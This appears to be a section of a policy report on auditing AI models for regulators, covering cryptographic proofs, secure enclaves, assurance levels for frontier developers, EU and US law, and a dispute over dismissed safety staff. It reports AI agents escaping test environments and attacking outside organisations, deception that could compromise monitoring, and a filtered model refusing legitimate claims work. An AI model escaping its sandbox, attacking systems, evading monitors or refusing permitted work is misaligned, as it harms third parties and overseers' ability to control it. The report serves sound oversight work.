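A proof is quick to check but slow to make. Xia, Xu and Wang explain in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) that the vendor's software has to account for every intermediate number in the calculation, using a kind of arithmetic that AI chips aren't designed for. As recently as April 2026, *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* called proofs for models with tens of billions of parameters "computationally prohibitive".

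That is no longer true. In November, *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) presented a system that proves the output of a 32-billion-parameter model on a single graphics processor. The paper also describes FlashProve, a system from the AI developer Anthropic that works on a much larger model. The table compares both with Liang and colleagues' system and with zkLLM, an earlier system covered in Xia and colleagues' survey.

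| System | Parameters | What the proof covers | Time to prove | Hides the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | 13 billion | 2,048 tokens | 803 seconds | Yes |
| zkLLMPoT | 13 billion | Main operations only, 512 tokens | 131 seconds | Yes |
| Sable | 32 billion | 4,096 tokens | 92.5 seconds | No |
| FlashProve | 401 billion, of which each token uses 16 billion | One output token after 1,024 tokens of text | About 9 seconds, in batches of 24 | Yes |

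The systems ran on different chips and prove different things, so the times are only roughly comparable, but they are short enough for a real audit. Solberg puts the cost of a 4,096-token request at 6.4 cents, so 300 test claims would cost about $19 and 30,000 about $1,920.

However, Sable suits only models whose weights are already public. Each proof reveals a little about the model, and Solberg estimates that about 20,000 proofs would be enough to reveal secret weights. The audit of 30,000 claims would therefore expose the model. FlashProve doesn't have this problem. By default it proves only one token of output, but that could be enough for a model that returns "approve" or "deny". At nine seconds each, 30,000 proofs would take one graphics processor a little over three days.

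Both systems produce proofs for a version of the model that calculates with whole numbers, and its outputs don't always match the original's. Solberg's version of the 32-billion-parameter model chose the same next token as the original 86.3% of the time. Whole-number versions of two other models scored within 1.7 percentage points of the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics. The vendor would have to sell the whole-number version for the audit to cover the model that insurers use.

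Vendors may also have to build the system themselves. *Beyond Training* (2026), a September review, found that none of the four vendors it examined offered such proofs as a product. It put this down to the extra time and computing the proofs take, but the November results weaken that objection considerably.

### Running the audit inside secure hardware

An auditor can also test a secret model inside a secure enclave, a protected part of a computer whose chip encrypts everything in memory so that even the machine's owner can't read it. The chip signs a fingerprint of the software it is running, using a secret key that the manufacturer built in. Engineers call this signature an attestation.

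In *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025), the auditor sends encrypted test cases and scoring code to the enclave, and the vendor sends its encrypted model. The enclave runs the test, and the chip signs a record that ties the result to the fingerprints of the model and the test. A public log stores the record. In the researchers' trial, a compressed model with 8 billion parameters ran about 100 times slower than on an ordinary graphics processor, mostly because the enclave didn't have one. Enclaves on newer graphics processors add less than 5% to the computation, according to Trask and colleagues.

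| | Zero-knowledge proof | Secure enclave |
|---|---|---|
| Whom the auditor has to trust | Nobody, if the cryptography and software are sound | The chip maker, and its independence from the cloud provider |
| Computing needed | 41 to 50 times the model's own calculation, in Sable | Less than 5% extra on suitable chips |
| Can the auditor hide the test cases from the vendor? | No, in the protocol described above | Yes |

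The last row may matter most to a regulator with a small budget. An auditor who uses an enclave can keep the test cases secret and reuse them, whereas the vendor in Liang and colleagues' protocol sees every case. But the whole method depends on the chip, because the signatures prove nothing if someone extracts its secret key, and researchers have found ways to attack several kinds of enclave. *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (2025) recommends enclaves when the parties trust the hardware, and zero-knowledge proofs for audits on request, when they want evidence they can check again later without trusting any hardware.

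The closest thing to a trial by a regulator took place in 2026. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) announced in August that Google had let outsiders test one of its smaller Gemini models in an enclave. The Singapore AI Safety Institute, a national body that tests AI, used secret prompts designed to draw out content that would be harmful in Singapore. Two non-profits, AVERI and MLCommons, ran a private set of safety tests.

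According to Trask and colleagues, the evaluators first practised on a mock version of the model. Each side then checked the chip's signature, uploaded its own material, and approved the code before the enclave ran it. Either side could hide parts of its code from the other, but hidden code could use only functions from an approved list, none of which could send data out. The evaluators received the overall scores, and the enclave then shut down.

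The method protects both sides unless the cloud provider and the chip maker collude. In this trial, Google owned the model and ran the cloud, so the evaluators relied on the chip makers not to help Google read their prompts. A regulator could reduce that risk by choosing a different cloud provider.

The trial was a clear advance on the one in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* (Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues), where the UK AI Safety Institute and Anthropic used an old public model and five rows of data in place of a secret model and secret data. That test took 28 minutes, and the two sides spent almost all of that time agreeing on what to run.

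But the Singapore institute tests models and does not license or punish vendors. No insurance or bank regulator appears to have tried enclaves or zero-knowledge proofs on a vendor's model. In the United States, NIST, the federal standards agency, is working with OpenMined, the non-profit that supplied the software for both trials, and expects the work to inform voluntary standards.

### Is the audited model the one in use?

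Neither a valid proof nor an enclave shows that the auditor chose the right test. The vendor can prove that its model decided 964 of 1,000 claims correctly even if the regulator needed to know how it handles rare diseases, or if the claims came from patients much younger than the insurer's.

A vendor could also commit to one model, pass the audit with it and then run a cheaper one for its customers. The fingerprint makes it possible to prevent this. Luck and colleagues describe an insurer that sends each customer a decision and a proof that the certified model made it. Schnabl and colleagues use an enclave that signs each output to link it to the audited model and its score.

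Both methods would also expose unannounced updates, because any change to the weights changes the fingerprint. Under the NAIC's proposed registry, by contrast, the vendor decides which changes are important enough to report.

For a model that handles millions of claims, it may be enough to prove a sample. The vendor could record every claim and output, and the regulator could later pick 1% at random and demand proofs. If the vendor had secretly used another model for 500 claims, the chance that the sample would include at least one of them is

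$$1-0.99^{500}\approx 99.3\%$$

With 2 million claims a year, the vendor would need to make 20,000 proofs, which would take one graphics processor about two days at FlashProve's speed.

The proofs would cover only what the model did with the information it received. An insurer could enter a claim wrongly, or deny one that the model had approved, and every proof would still be valid. To catch either problem, the regulator would have to compare the proven outputs with the insurer's own files and the letters it sent to customers.

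## Frontier AI developers: outside audits of models and companies

Test cases and cryptographic proofs work best on a model with one narrow job, such as approving or denying claims. Many deployers now build on general-purpose models, which can write, program and operate other software. A few companies, known as frontier developers, make the most capable ones.

Suppose an insurer rents a frontier AI model to handle home insurance claims. The insurer writes the model's instructions, connects the model to its policy documents, and lets it pay claims of up to $2,000 without human approval. The insurer can test the resulting assistant, but it can't see how the developer trained the model, which safety tests the developer ran, or who can copy the weights. The state insurance regulator, which has no authority over the developer, can't see these things either. A developer with thousands of business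 customers won't open its offices to examiners from every customer's regulator, but one outside audit of the developer could, in principle, serve all of those regulators.

### An audit of the whole company

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that outside auditors use secure access to non-public information to verify a developer's claims about safety and security, and to compare its systems and practices with relevant standards. Miles Brundage used to lead policy research at OpenAI and now runs AVERI, one of the non-profits that tested Google's model in a secure enclave. Some of his co-authors work for organisations that already assess AI models, such as METR and Apollo Research, so they have an interest in demand for audits.

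The audits would cover four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, such as cyberattacks; unintended behaviour, such as harmful errors; theft of models or user data; and social harms, such as addiction to AI.

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine the whole company because an accurate finding about one part can mislead people about the rest. They call this an abstraction error and describe four ways it can happen:

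- The auditor examines the developer's best-known product, while a version customised for one client has weaker safeguards.
- The model stays the same, but the developer changes a filter, adds a tool or sends some users to a different model.
- A model refuses harmful requests in a chat, but causes harm when software links it to other tools and lets it work for hours.
- The public product has strong access controls, while the weights sit on poorly protected servers.

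Auditors would therefore study a developer's computing hardware and decision-making as well as its models. For example, records of the developer's chip use might reveal a large training run that it had not mentioned.

### The four AI Assurance Levels

Audits would differ in depth, and each report would state its AI Assurance Level (AAL).

| Level | What the auditor sees | Duration | A conclusion it could support | What it could miss |
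|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Several versions of one system through black-box access, with safety filters on and off; some internal information; the company's written statements | A few weeks to a few months | Tests found no evidence that the system can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack | Abilities that are hard to bring out; gaps between documents and practice |
| AAL-2, moderate | Some internals of key systems; samples of training data and logs; records of decisions and incidents; staff in several departments | Months at least | The auditor reproduced the company's tests, and the company followed its release procedure | Faults in areas the auditor didn't sample; sophisticated fraud |
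| AAL-3, high | Everything inside all models; training data; any process or decision the auditor wants to examine | Several years | The company made no undisclosed training run above an agreed size | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself |
| AAL-4, very high | Tamper-evident records from hardware and software; facilities, at short notice; several audit teams take part | Continuous | The company kept to agreed restrictions, even if it had tried to cheat | Entirely new methods of deception |

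Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI, which they define as general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the best. They recommend AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers, for instance those that had a system within three months of the best at some point in the past year. In January 2026 they expected AAL-2 to become practical by the middle of the year. They thought AAL-3 might be ready in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, but only with heavy investment, and they don't say which companies should meet these two levels.

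The names of the levels can mislead a regulator. At AAL-1 the auditor accepts much of what the company says without checking it, and Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that such work would not count as an audit under some standards in other fields. They require someone other than the developer to pay the auditor only at AAL-3 and above. At the two levels they recommend today, the developer could pay its own auditor, as polluting plants did in Gujarat before the reforms. Brundage and colleagues do want terms that stop developers from shopping for a favourable auditor.

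The proposal handles updates better than a three-year ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. Each finding would list the conditions under which it holds and lapse automatically if any of them changed. Auditors would review slow-moving matters such as governance periodically, examine new releases and serious incidents as they happened, and use software to watch for daily changes.

### What developers allow now

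The companies themselves describe a smaller role for outsiders. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, described its members' practice in *Third-Party Assessments* (2025). An outside assessor can repeat the developer's tests or review its reasoning to confirm its work, or use different methods to check its conclusions. Developers also hire outsiders for skills they lack, such as expertise in biological weapons.

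The Forum says these assessments complement a developer's internal safety work rather than replace it. Developers decide when to bring in assessors and how deeply they look. The Forum's report doesn't cover regulatory compliance or broader auditing, so it doesn't argue against Brundage and colleagues' proposal. But Brundage and colleagues would let an auditor change the scope when a concern emerges, whereas a Forum member can limit an assessment to the questions it wants answered.

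METR, a non-profit that studies whether AI systems could escape human control, has done both narrow and broad assessments. In *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, it checked part of an Anthropic risk report. METR read five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version, saw a draft of the company's internal review and got answers to more than two dozen questions. This access let it judge the report's reasoning better than an outsider could from the published text.

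Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR more non-public information and more editorial independence for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* than it had in its earlier work with developers. According to METR's summary, which Backlist reposted, METR tested internal models, read their written reasoning and sent each company a private report. The companies could decide which non-public evidence METR published, but had no editorial control. This is an improvement on a 2025 review, in which OpenAI had METR delete a reference to an unpublished draft, though METR's conclusions stayed the same (METR, 2025). The newer arrangement probably falls between AAL-1 and AAL-2. Readers still have to trust that the withheld evidence would not have changed their minds.

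Even a government body may be unable to check the version of a model that customers will use. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that the UK AI Security Institute was unable to verify the final safeguards on OpenAI's GPT-5.5. OpenAI said it had fixed a weakness and that its own campaigns with outside testers had confirmed the fix. OpenAI may well be right, but a bank that relied on the institute's work would have an assessment of a different configuration from the one it was using.

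### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act gives a public authority direct power over developers. It requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce the models' risks, and a code of practice sets out one way to comply. Developers that sign the code must give qualified independent evaluators adequate access, information and time, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). The code allows exceptions, for example when a developer has searched for a qualified evaluator and found none.

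Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to investigate developers and fine them up to 3% of their yearly sales. Under Article 92 of the Act, it can also ask for access to a model's source code and evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts, so it doesn't have to rely on an auditor chosen by the developer. National bank and insurance supervisors do not have this power over general-purpose models and would depend on what the Commission shares with them.

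Two incidents gave the Commission its first chance to use these powers. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic said that its model Claude had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Euronews report that both companies gave the Commission documents voluntarily, but that the Commission judged them insufficient and sent formal requests for information. The Commission's first requests to leading developers covered security, external evaluation and monitoring of how people use models.

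Bloomberg reported on December 4 that formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic could begin that month or in January, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). A Commission spokesperson said only that the Commission was assessing the companies' replies. The Act exempts research, and some lawyers argue that the exemption covers both incidents because they happened during testing. People familiar with the Commission's plans think the incidents might still count as failures to assess risk. If the lawyers are right, the Commission's authority would be weakest over internal testing, which an audit of the whole company is supposed to include.

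American states have concentrated on disclosure, though Illinois has now made audits compulsory.

| Rule | Outside assessment | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | Signatories give independent evaluators access, with exceptions | In use; the Commission can enforce the Act behind it |
| California's SB 53 | Developers describe how they use outside assessors, but need not hire an auditor | In force since January 2026 |
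| New York's RAISE Act | No compulsory audit | Due to take effect in January 2027 |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Yearly independent audit and a published summary, for frontier developers with revenue above $500 million | Audits start in January 2028 |

California's law also requires developers to report serious incidents and protects whistleblowers. Brundage and colleagues judge that the California and New York laws fully cover information security, partly cover misuse and unintended behaviour, and leave out social harms. They judge that the EU code fully covers the first three and partly covers social harms.

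New York's law may be the most useful to financial regulators. When the governor signed it in December 2025, she announced an office within the Department of Financial Services to oversee developers. The department also supervises the state's banks and insurers, so staff examining the claims assistant could ask colleagues what the model's developer had disclosed. In most other states, the insurance department would have to find out which agency, if any, held that information.

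### The dismissals at OpenAI

A dispute at OpenAI in October 2026 shows how much even an unpaid assessor can depend on a company. OpenAI had asked METR to investigate the Hugging Face hack. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) explain in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the three investigators spent six days on OpenAI's premises. They state that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where the report notes it.

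According to MINT Research, OpenAI and the investigators had agreed on a scope that excluded how the behaviour arose during training. In the online discussion of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, one reader objected that the investigators had no access to the model responsible for 95% of the activity. Another pointed out that OpenAI had let them return twice when their initial access proved too narrow. Both can be true, and in each case OpenAI decided what the investigators could see.

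On October 1 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had dismissed three members of its safety staff: Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been METR's technical contact during the investigation, and Balesni had also worked on it. Korbak said OpenAI told him orally, without giving details, that it dismissed him because of how he had communicated with METR. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) quotes him as saying, "Talking to METR was my job." Balesni said OpenAI accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He denied sharing the company's intellectual property. Wang said OpenAI's stated reason for dismissing her was that she had opened an executive's email. She said OpenAI had given her that access for her work and had not removed it when she asked.

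OpenAI disputes their account. It said all three had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information, more than once, and that the violations went beyond their work with an outside evaluator, according to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). OpenAI said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" in a statement quoted in ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). It also said it was still committed to outside evaluators. METR declined to comment. OpenAI has not published the specific violations, so outsiders cannot tell which account is right.

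The three wrote in a public letter that OpenAI might use their dismissals to justify ending its work with METR or narrowing auditors' access. The reporting gives no sign that it has done so. But the episode could weaken future audits whichever account is true. An auditor at AAL-2 relies on interviews to learn how a developer really makes decisions. Staff who have heard a colleague blame his dismissal on his contact with an evaluator may give shorter and safer answers, which the auditor could not easily tell from complete ones.

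Developers need to protect their secrets, so employees can't be free to tell auditors everything. Brundage and colleagues want written agreements on what auditors may examine and how they may use it, with independent mediation of disputes. Those agreements could also state what employees may tell auditors, and protect employees who follow the rules. California's whistleblower protections may not be enough, because answering an auditor's routine questions is not obviously whistleblowing.

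Changing who pays would remove only part of auditors' dependence on developers. AVERI refuses money from frontier developers and their executives, but accepts free use of their models. METR also gets access and computing resources from the companies it assesses. Brundage has suggested that developers could pay auditors without choosing them, or pay into a common fund. However, even an auditor with secure funding learns little if the developer denies it access, so it also needs a right of access that the developer cannot withdraw.

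METR wants independent researchers to lead or review investigations of serious incidents, run the models involved and analyse the training data, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. Apollo Research also proposes letting outsiders examine unfinished versions of a model and the developer's response to warning signs during training, since tests of the finished model may miss problems that appeared earlier.

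### What carries over to an insurer's claims assistant

If the developer behind the claims assistant passed an AAL-2 audit and the insurer gave the report to its regulator, the regulator could use it to answer some of its questions much better than others.

| Regulator's question | Does the developer's audit help? |
|---|---|
| Does the developer protect the weights and the customer data it holds? | Yes, for the systems the auditor examined |
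| Are the developer's published test results reliable? | Yes, for the tests the auditor repeated |
| Does the developer test new versions before release? | Yes, but the insurer also needs to hear about each change |
| Does the model tend to exceed its instructions? | Partly; the insurer's tools and instructions may change how it behaves |
| Does the assistant pay valid claims? | No |
| Does it treat policyholders fairly? | No |
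| Could it make a large payment by mistake? | No; that depends on the permissions the insurer set |
| Would the insurer's staff notice a fault and stop it? | No |

The first three answers are valuable because the insurer could not get them by testing the assistant. The last four depend on the insurer's instructions, documents, permissions and staff, which the developer's auditor never saw. Brundage and colleagues warn about changed settings and unsafe combinations of safe parts, and both warnings apply here because the insurer has built a new system from the developer's model.

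The auditor and the insurance regulator may also judge the model by different criteria. Suppose the developer tightens a filter to stop the model from helping arsonists, and the auditor confirms that the filter works. But the insurer's assistant now refuses to read fire investigators' reports, so customers whose houses have burned down wait weeks longer than those with water damage.

A simple calculation shows how far the developer's audit can take the regulator. The assistant is sound only if both the model and the insurer's use of it are sound:

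$$P(\text{assistant sound})=P(\text{model sound})\times P(\text{use sound}\mid\text{model sound})$$

Suppose the regulator is 90% confident that the model is sound and, if it is, 80% confident in how the insurer uses it.

| Evidence | Model | Use | Assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither audit nor testing | 90% | 80% | 72% |
| Audit of the developer | 98% | 80% | 78% |
| Insurer's own testing | 90% | 95% | 86% |
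| Both | 98% | 95% | 93% |

Even a perfect audit of the developer could not raise the regulator's confidence in the assistant above 80%. The insurer's tests help more in this example because the insurer's use of the model is the weaker part. For an assistant that only summarises documents for staff, the insurer's use might carry little risk and the developer's security might matter more.

The audit would be more useful if the report named the exact versions and settings the auditor examined, and if the developer told its customers when either changed. The regulator would also need more than a public summary. Brundage and colleagues propose giving full reports to a developer's board and executives, and in some cases to regulators, but an insurance department with no authority over the developer may not be among those regulators. It could ask the insurer to obtain the report, but the insurer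 would have the same trouble bargaining for it that insurers have with smaller vendors.

### Cost, secrecy and the supply of auditors

Brundage and colleagues estimate, with "very high uncertainty", that an AAL-1 audit might cost $300,000 to $600,000, an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, and the higher levels several million dollars a year. A $1 million audit would take 0.2% of a year's revenue for a developer at Illinois's threshold of $500 million. If 2,000 business customers shared that cost, each would pay $500, far less than for its own audit. A start-up with $5 million in revenue would struggle to afford even an AAL-1 audit, at 6% to 12% of its revenue, which is a good reason to have a threshold.

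The cost estimates may be too low for some kinds of testing. In Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026), one evaluator said that testing whether a model can exploit serious, unpublished software flaws would mean buying information about them at $50,000 to $100,000 per flaw. Twenty flaws would cost $1 million to $2 million, or one to two times the cost of an entire AAL-2 audit.

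Developers also have good reason to worry about leaks, because a rival or hostile government with a copy of the weights could use the model without its safeguards. Brundage and colleagues reply that auditors can work on the developer's premises or on monitored computers, and that different auditors can see different parts of the company. They also note that thieves have stolen research secrets from at least two frontier developers. Although giving an auditor access creates another possible source of leaks, the auditor may find several existing security weaknesses.

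Secure enclaves can't yet replace these arrangements. In Google's August trial, AVERI accepted that it couldn't inspect all of Google's code, and Google's own services signed the record of what the enclave had run, according to MINT Research. The trial also used a model small enough to fit on one graphics processor. AVERI gave its results to Google in confidence and nobody published a safety score, so other companies' regulators learned that the method works but not how the model performed.

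The shortage of auditors may be harder to solve than the cost. The Frontier Model Forum says that few organisations can do rigorous and secure assessments, and that a lack of technical standards makes their results hard to compare. If ten developers each needed an AAL-2 audit from eight people working for six months, the audits would occupy 40 full-time auditors for a year. That is a small number by the standards of financial auditing, but developers also want to hire people with the same skills, and AAL-3 would keep many auditors at one company for years. Brundage and colleagues suggest accrediting auditors and letting a lead auditor bring in specialists from other firms. Illinois's 2028 start date gives the market some time to grow, but if there are still too few qualified auditors by then, developers could end up buying quick, cheap audits like the ones Gujarat's plants used to buy.

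### False comfort

A developer could advertise an AAL-1 report as proof that its model is safe, and a deployer might then test its own system less. In the example above, the audit might raise confidence in the model from 90% to 98%. But if the insurer then skipped the tests that had made the regulator 95% confident in its use of the model, confidence in the assistant would fall from 86% to 78%. Thousands of other deployers might make the same mistake after reading the same report.

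Brundage and colleagues mainly propose that audits state their assurance level, their assumptions and the conditions under which their findings lapse, so that the limits are hard to miss. They also want a body that inspects the auditors and can revoke their accreditation, modelled on the US board that oversees auditors of public companies. Stating the limits may have little effect on its own, but the new body could also repeat some of the auditors' tests, as the engineering colleges did in Gujarat.

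Regulators can address what an outside audit doesn't cover. For example, an insurance department can accept the audit as evidence about the developer's security and testing, but still require an insurer to test the assistant on the insurer's past claims before using it to make payments.
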